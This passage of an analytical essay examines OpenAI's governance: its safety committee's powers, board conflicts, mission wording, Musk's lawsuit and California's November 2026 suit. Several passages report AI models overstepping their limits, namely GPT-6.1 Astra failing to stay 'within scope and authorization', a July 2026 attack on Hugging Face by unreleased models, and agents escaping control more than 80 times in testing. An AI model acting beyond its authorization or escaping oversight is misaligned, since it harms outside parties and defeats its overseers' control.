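The committee's power to stop a model from being trained is less certain. The MOU gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", but mentions halting only for releases. The approval right is broad enough to cover a dangerous training run, and Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, guessed that the committee could probably block one. The July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which involved models OpenAI had not released, showed that oversight at release can come too late.

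| Document | What it governs | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| The PBC's certificate of incorporation | The mission-only duty | Yes |
| The California MOU and the Delaware statement | The committee's minimum powers | Yes |
| The written consent of September 2024 | The committee's authority in detail | No |
| The contract between the Foundation and the PBC | The committee's approval right | No, but OpenAI must give California a copy |
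| The Support and Services Agreement | The staff, models and other help the Foundation can demand | No |
| The Preparedness Framework | The thresholds that staff apply first | Yes |

The public therefore knows that the committee can halt a release but not how many members must agree, what happens if they split evenly, or whether management can appeal to the full board. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to publish the written consent, and was still asking ten months later. Publishing the committee's voting rules seems unlikely to help an attacker, though OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some security procedures private.

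The published framework is also out of date. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring. As of September 2026, it didn't reflect the committee's place in the Foundation or its power to go beyond the thresholds. In August, OpenAI said it would update the framework.

### The people on the committee and the boards

In November 2025 the committee had four members. Kolter is a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, Paul Nakasone is a retired general with a background in cybersecurity, and Nicole Seligman was Sony's general counsel. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Wiblin thought the members' skills complemented each other, and Whitmer said it was "not crazy" to think this was quite a good team. But everyone except Kolter also sat on the board of the PBC, the company the committee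 was checking.

On safety questions, this overlap creates less legal conflict than it seems to. Nakasone owes his duty to the mission when he sits on the committee, and the certificate lets him consider only the mission when the PBC's board discusses safety. His duties in the two roles differ on questions of profit. But if he has spent the morning approving a sales forecast that assumes an October release, he would need unusual discipline to disregard it when considering safety that afternoon.

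Directors' outside interests add to this. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten people then on the Foundation's board had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the bank executives who joined in July, run Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. Before those two joined, OpenAI described all the directors except Altman as independent. That is accurate if independence means not working for OpenAI, but the MOU also requires independent directors to have no relationships that "could compromise their judgment".

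The overlap also makes the committee less secure. The Foundation must tell California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the MOU's only rule about membership is that the chair must stay off the PBC's board. A Foundation board made up mostly of PBC directors could presumably replace a stubborn committee member without warning either state.

Not For Private Gain warned that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal primarily to the company, their power to choose the PBC's board would mainly strengthen them against big stockholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025, possibly to fend off an unwanted takeover. Such powers could also protect the mission, but only that use helps the public.

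Stockholders could use their two-thirds vote to remove PBC directors whom they consider too cautious. If the PBC's board consists of the nine directors who serve on both boards, stockholders other than the Foundation could remove at most three in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Losing a seat on the PBC's board would not by itself remove anyone from the committee, and Kolter has no PBC seat. The threat to the committee is therefore fairly weak, though a director who enjoys being on the company's board might still prefer to avoid a dispute with stockholders.

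The chief executive has also become harder to dismiss. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire*, dismissal used to take a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, but bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors. There are eight such directors, so any three could keep Altman in his job. The Foundation could replace them first, but that would be a slow way to deal with a chief executive who resisted the committee.

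Whitmer worried most that the work would fall to "four volunteer corporate directors" with no staff. Wiblin suggested that dozens of technical advisers would not be excessive. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but found no public evidence of anyone dedicated to oversight. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive of its own.

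OpenAI seems to see the Foundation's job differently. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had its own AI safety researchers. He answered that the PBC "is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Safety research makes sense where the models are, but overseeing that research is a separate job. A committee that borrows all its experts from the PBC has to rely on people whose careers depend on the managers they are checking.

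### The missing word "safely"

The nonprofit states its mission in its annual tax filing. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, it is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026) traced these changes for Fortune in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Among the texts she reproduces, only those for 2022 and 2023 contain the word "safely", although she wrote that every filing before the one for 2024 did. The older ones mention safe AI in other ways.

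Based on this change in the tax wording, the *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but the nonprofit's legal purpose had not made safety a condition either. The 2020 certificate, which Wiblin read out on 80,000 Hours, says only that the nonprofit "may" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology. The new tax wording is closer to that legal purpose than the old.

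OpenAI says "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". It still says online that its mission requires progress on capability, safety and positive impact together.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, has a better argument than the Report Card. He wrote that since neither the Foundation's mission nor the PBC's explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it." The certificate's clause, which is specifically about safety and security, partly meets his objection. But it requires directors to consider only the mission, so what they must consider depends on the mission's wording. A mission to benefit humanity *safely* would make safety a condition, while the shorter wording lets a director weigh danger against the medicines and scientific discoveries that a faster release might bring.

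The same revision removed the phrase about financial return, a change that has received less attention. That phrase was never part of the legal purpose either, but it described the nonprofit's old position better than "safely" did. The duty to consider only the mission restores a little of what the phrase promised on safety questions.

### The record so far

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times, the committee's requests for more information before its final review had ended up causing a delay. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

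It is encouraging that, by Kolter's account, the committee has delayed models, since a committee that never delayed anything would probably not be reading the evaluations very carefully. But he did not say which models it delayed, for how long, or whether it did so before or after the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays were short and cost OpenAI little. If they cost little, they don't show much about what would happen if a refusal cost the company billions of dollars.

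Paul Christiano's appointment in September is the clearest improvement to the committee's parent board. He once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also studies alignment. Not For Private Gain had asked in 2025 for a new director with expertise in overseeing safety decisions, which he plainly has. He and Kolter are only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, so they can't win a vote of the full board by themselves, but their votes would count for much more on a committee of four or five.

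Not For Private Gain's September assessment came too early to take account of Christiano. It rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments:

- five compliant;
- eight presumed compliant;
- three potentially noncompliant;
- one partially compliant;
- one uncertain;
- two still to be determined, including the second nonprofit-only director, whom OpenAI has since appointed.

The eight "presumed" ratings are probably the most informative. They include the committee's approval right and the chair's right to observe PBC meetings. The group saw no sign of a breach in these cases, but outsiders could check very little.

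The group gave one of its "potentially noncompliant" ratings to the mission-only duty because it thought several incidents during the year called OpenAI's priorities into question. These incidents are weak evidence of a breach, because directors can consider only the mission and still make a bad decision, or never hear about a problem. Showing a breach would require knowing what the directors discussed. In 2025, the group had said it hoped the attorneys general would require the committee to document its reasons for important decisions as it made them. Such records would also protect directors who had done their job.

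The other two such ratings concern the Foundation's resources and the independence of the PBC's directors. The group's rating on resources is better supported, because outsiders can observe a shortage of staff more easily than a director's motives.

The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher and less careful. For example, it says Christiano was appointed "at the last minute", though OpenAI had weeks to spare.

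Its claims about safety staff need more correction. According to the critics' summary, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the details they give spread those closures over roughly two years. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October, a year or more before the restructuring. The critics also write that the MOU requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, but it actually requires the PBC to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation asks for too little, the PBC may not have broken any promise. That is arguably a worse problem, because the Foundation's directors would be at fault.

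### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the company acted on concerns raised by its own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

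OpenAI's public explanation suggests that management ordered the delay. Researchers raised the concerns and a company executive announced the result, and neither report mentions the committee. The committee may have played some part, since company leaders brief it on major releases and Kolter has said its questions can cause delays. But there is no public evidence that it ordered this delay.

The decision is a good sign about OpenAI's managers, who gave up an important launch during an intense race. It is much weaker evidence about the committee, whose power matters most when managers want to release a model and the committee thinks they shouldn't. Kolter's two formal requests are better evidence of that power, even without the details.

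Pressure on the committee may grow if OpenAI sells shares to the public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a listing. OpenAI has some time to answer because it has decided to delay the listing (Huo 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, NPR).

### Whether a halt could replace stop-and-assist

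In a hypothetical case, Anthropic is likely to build AGI within two years and is at least as careful as OpenAI, and OpenAI has a new model that passes every test in its own policy. The committee could still refuse to release the model, on the ground that the release would speed up a race that leaves no time for precautions. Managers would object that a race is not a defect in the model. The committee could answer that the MOU lets it go beyond the thresholds and treats its decisions as safety decisions. It would have a reasonable case and would not have to define AGI or decide whether Anthropic had met the Charter's test.

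If the committee blocked the release of one model, OpenAI could still compete by selling its older models, using the new one internally and training its successor. After holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. To stop OpenAI from competing, the committee would have to block one model after another, and probably stop the training as well. It would then be deciding whether OpenAI should remain a frontier AI company, and the PBC's board could reasonably claim that decision for itself.

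The mission-only duty would then become more important than the committee. If the directors treated the race as a safety issue, they could not consider what withdrawing would cost stockholders, but they could consider the Charter's statement that OpenAI fulfils its mission if it helps someone else achieve it. The duty therefore removes the most obvious legal objection to withdrawing, much as the rule putting the Charter ahead of profit did before 2025. It doesn't require the directors to withdraw, and they could sincerely conclude that humanity would be better off with OpenAI still in the race.

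Neither power helps much with the second half of the promise, assisting the rival. The committee can restrain the PBC, and it might barely justify sharing a safety technique as a "mitigation measure". The PBC's board would decide whether to give a competitor OpenAI's researchers, computing power or model weights, and the Foundation would also have to approve if this amounted to a sale of material assets. The Foundation could appoint directors who favoured helping the rival, but most of the people making those appointments would be choosing their own replacements.

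A halt works better than stop-and-assist when the rivals are careless, when there are several of them, or when the danger comes from OpenAI's own model. Stop-and-assist was meant for a race that becomes dangerous even though each company can justify each of its releases. A committee that reviews one model at a time might have good reasons to approve every model throughout such a race.

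## Who can enforce the promises in court

If OpenAI's directors ignored a promise about AGI, most of the people the promise was supposed to protect could not sue them. A court will hear a case only from someone with a recognised legal interest in it, and hardly anyone has such an interest in some of the promises. Elon Musk has come closest to testing them, but he lost at trial in 2026 because he had sued too late, and the case ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

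### Who has a right to sue

| Plaintiff | What it would have to show | Promises it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| A donor | The gift had a specific charitable purpose, OpenAI violated it, and the donor sued in time | Nonprofit control, and possibly the profit caps |
| A PBC stockholder | Enough stock to qualify, and a decision that was uninformed, conflicted or indefensible | The PBC's duty to weigh its mission against profit |
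| The Foundation | The PBC broke its certificate or a contract with the Foundation | The safety committee's power to halt a release; the Foundation's access to models |
| Microsoft | OpenAI broke their contract | Microsoft's own licence and payments |
| An attorney general | OpenAI broke its 2025 undertakings, or the Foundation's directors neglected the mission | Nonprofit control and the mission; stop-and-assist only as evidence of what the mission requires |
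| A member of the public | A personal injury under some other law | None directly |

Delaware makes it hard for stockholders to enforce a PBC's public purpose. Under section 367 of the state's corporation law, stockholders who sue over how directors balanced profit and public benefit must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that is about $17 billion of stock.

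A stock-market listing would greatly lower the threshold for suing, to $2 million of stock, so a small fund could bring a case. It would still struggle to win, because Delaware law protects directors whose decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that every sensible person would reject. A stockholder might argue that the threshold doesn't apply to the mission-only duty on safety, because that duty involves no balancing, but a court might disagree.

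The Foundation has better claims, but its board would have to vote to sue a company that most board members also direct. But Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lets a single director of a charity sue over a breach of charitable trust, the duty to use property for the charitable purpose it was given for. The judge in Musk's case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, held that the section covers OpenAI even though the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, because its assets and main business are in California. If other judges agree, Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano could sue without the board's approval.

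Microsoft can enforce its own contract, but that contract no longer denies it access to AGI. A rival such as Anthropic has no contract to enforce. To enforce the Charter's stop-and-assist promise, it would probably have to prove that it reasonably relied on the Charter and lost something as a result, for example by delaying a training run because it expected OpenAI to stop competing.

Members of the public can sue over their own injuries. A Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state, according to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, but that case was about product safety. People who object to how OpenAI treats its charity usually have to persuade an attorney general to act. The Economic Security Project announced that a coalition that wanted California to revisit its 2025 agreement with OpenAI had asked Attorney General Rob Bonta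 for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Bonta can also authorise a private person to bring a charity case, but he doesn't have to.

### Musk's argument that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in San Francisco Superior Court. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. His lawyers cited Microsoft's own researchers, who had written in 2023 that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete version of AGI.

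Musk's argument that GPT-4 was AGI was weak. An incomplete version of AGI is not AGI, and GPT-4 plainly couldn't do most paid work better than people, which was the test in both the Charter and the 2019 contract. Musk wasn't a party to that contract, and by his own account it let the nonprofit's board decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He would have needed to show that the board had breached a duty to declare AGI.

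Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, before a judge had ruled on any of this. He sued again in federal court on 5 August. That November, his *First Amended Complaint* (2024) listed 26 claims, from breach of charitable trust to antitrust violations and racketeering. By January 2026 the case had become a dispute about the nonprofit's money and structure, and none of the remaining claims required the court to decide whether AGI existed.

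### The 2025 rulings

Musk's most urgent request was for an injunction to stop OpenAI from restructuring before the trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025 but offered him an early trial. She called it a "toss-up" whether he had a valid charitable trust claim, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

But she also wrote that if Musk's donations had created a trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs" in the event of a breach. Her reason was that Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, Lovely took this to mean that she would have granted the injunction if Musk's right to sue had been clear. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control two months later, and the judge's comments probably added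 to the pressure from the attorneys general.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk's position. One of them said OpenAI had used its Charter and mission "all along as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief because it contained factual assertions and didn't help her with the legal questions. The former employees could still have testified, but only if Musk or OpenAI had called them.

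On 1 May the judge dismissed some of Musk's claims, including breach of fiduciary duty, and let others proceed, including fraud and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense). She had already deferred the antitrust claims to a second phase of the case.

### Whether Musk's money came with conditions

OpenAI then asked the judge to decide the main claims without a trial. She refused on 15 January 2026, in a ruling that FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

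OpenAI argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. Judge Gonzalez Rogers relied on a 2005 California case in which the court let a donor sue UCLA after the university failed to appoint anyone qualified to the heart and chest surgery professorship the donor had paid for. She also cited a 1964 decision in which the California Supreme Court found "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) reports that OpenAI had accused Musk of trying to "usurp" the authority of the two states that approved its restructuring. The 1964 decision is a good answer to that accusation, because donors can notice problems that a busy attorney general misses.

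OpenAI's second objection was that Musk had given his roughly $38 million through intermediaries, mainly charitable accounts at Fidelity and Vanguard he could advise on but no longer owned. The judge rejected this too. Many wealthy donors give this way, and she thought a ruling for OpenAI would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

OpenAI had a better argument about the gifts themselves. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said that Musk's money was a general gift. Musk testified that he gave it on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial.

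Musk's best evidence was an email he sent in September 2017, telling his co-founders to do something on their own "or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote in private notes that if they switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie."

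The email is limited as evidence that Musk's donations were conditional, because he had already given most of the money. He had paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and after leaving the board in February 2018 he gave just under $10 million more for office rent. He had also proposed in those years that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", which suggests he was not determined to keep it apart from business. OpenAI could also argue that it remained a nonprofit, with a for-profit subsidiary.

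Neither of Musk's conditions mentions AGI. He made most of his donations before OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, so he could hardly have given that money because of its stop-and-assist clause. If he had won, the court might have restored the nonprofit's full control of the business and some of its power over AGI. But enforcing his open-source condition could have reduced that power, because the nonprofit couldn't reserve AGI for itself if it had to publish it.

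### The trial and the verdict

Three days before jury selection, the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). He still had claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped with the breach. Dropping the fraud claims also made Brockman's notes less useful, because Musk no longer had to prove that anyone intended to deceive him.

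The jury heard three weeks of testimony. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that "you can't steal a charity" and compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and started selling the Picassos. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and sued only after OpenAI succeeded and he had started a competitor, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were unconditional and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported.

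Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). He also wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he had given. The judge had reserved the decision on remedies for herself, and the expert was an hour into his testimony when the jury finished.

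On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely, along with the claim against Microsoft. Neither she nor the jury decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached one.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered the problem or should have. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so the cutoff dates for discovery were August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped his regular donations in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft", which makes it hard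 to believe that he suspected nothing until 2023.

Musk's answer depended on the profit caps. He said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 removed them. But that deal still capped what Microsoft could receive at $60 billion, and the cap was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. Musk could fairly say that a cap rising that fast would do little to limit Microsoft's profits, but that is a weaker claim than saying the caps were gone.

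After the verdict, Musk called it a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it "a substantive one" and told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". Savitt had a point about timing, because the jurors had to decide what Musk knew and when. But they did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises, so he was wrong to present the verdict as a finding that it had.

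Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Appeals courts rarely overturn a finding of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for this one that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". If Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be more proceedings in her court, perhaps including a first decision on whether the trust existed. Such an appeal often takes a year or more.

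### What the verdict settles

The verdict settles the deadline for Musk's claims but almost nothing about AGI, and it doesn't bind other donors or either state. Investors' capped interests ended only with the October 2025 recapitalization, more than a year after Musk filed his federal case, so a challenge to that transaction would have its own deadline. A donor with a three-year limit would have until about October 2028 to sue. California generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so Bonta or a successor could perhaps challenge OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets until 2029. Bonta's agreement not to object to the recapitalization would make any claim about that deal much harder.

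The January ruling may help other donors more than the verdict hurts them. OpenAI says it received $137 million in cash donations, so about $99 million came from donors other than Musk. A donor who gave after April 2018 and wrote the Charter's principles into the terms of the gift would be the private plaintiff best placed to enforce the stop-and-assist promise. No such gift is publicly known, and another judge could read California's law on donors more narrowly.

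The case also shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company breaks gradually. Musk's lawyers argued that he hadn't sued sooner because OpenAI had changed "by a matter of degrees". A plaintiff who sues at the first sign of trouble may be told that nothing has gone wrong yet, but waiting for proof could mean missing the filing deadline. Anyone trying to enforce the Charter could face the same problem if AGI arrives gradually. OpenAI could deny for years that a rival was close to AGI, then argue that the rival had obviously been close all along and the plaintiff should have sued earlier.

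### What the exhibits added

Musk's lawsuit revealed facts that OpenAI had never published, some of which clarify the profit caps. Gonzalez Rogers listed the most that Microsoft could receive from each of its three main investments.

| Year | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
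| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6, then rising |

The three limits add up to $92 billion, exactly the target return in Microsoft's planning documents, so Microsoft was apparently planning to collect the maximum. The last row confirms earlier reports that some caps would rise every year. If the first increase took effect in January 2025, the $60 billion limit would have reached about $370 billion in January 2034. Other investors' terms may have been different.

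A representative of OpenAI testified that the overall limit on payouts to investors in the 2019 subsidiary was "north of $250 billion", and that the nonprofit would share in the residual profits only after investors had received that much. If the limit was $250 billion, the caps would have been worth more to the nonprofit than a 26% stake once lifetime payouts passed about $340 billion. Later investments and the annual increases had probably raised the limit by 2025. The $250 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the $100 billion in the leaked 2023 definition of AGI, unless the two covered different investors.

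The exhibits also showed how early the nonprofit's control came into question. In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit, whose power over AGI then depended on its control of the subsidiary. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that aimed, in part, to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI didn't carry out those plans. But when Altman told the Senate the next year that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern, he didn't mention that he had considered ending the nonprofit's control.

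Microsoft's Kevin Scott had doubts even earlier. In his March 2018 email, he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge cited the email as evidence that Microsoft may have known of the alleged breach, but wondering what the donors would think isn't the same as knowing that OpenAI owed them a legal duty.

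### California's suit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

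The state relies on two laws that apply to any business. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets officials act against something that endangers the community. The California Attorney General's announcement of the case, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), describes no claim for breach of the 2025 MOU or under charity law. Neither the announcement nor the complaint's introduction mentions the MOU, the Charter or OpenAI's charitable mission.

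Bonta would have had some reason to use the MOU. When he accepted the restructuring in October 2025, he said his office had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". The new complaint accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The MOU requires OpenAI to give the state timely information about its operations, so failing to provide it could also be a breach of contract.

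Bonta probably chose the two general laws because they are easier to use. The state can prove that OpenAI misled people by comparing its public statements with its conduct, and need not show what directors were thinking or whether they put the mission first. The Unfair Competition Law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while the MOU sets no fines. The choice suggests that California will treat OpenAI like other companies when it can, and keep the MOU for disputes about the charity and its control of the business. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one case, and an attack on another company's computers suits nuisance law unusually well.

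The Unfair Competition Law could also give California a way to enforce promises that OpenAI has only published. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. It could make a similar argument about the Charter if OpenAI told customers that it still followed stop-and-assist after privately deciding that it never would. Because the violation would be the misleading statement, a judge could order OpenAI to correct it, but would be much less likely to order OpenAI to help Anthropic.

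The suit is awkward for the Foundation because Bonta must also protect its charitable assets, and any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of them. An injunction might serve the public better than a fine. California wants the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger, which could mean stricter isolation and monitoring of experimental models. Such an order would apply during training and testing, where the safety committee's authority is less certain than over releases.
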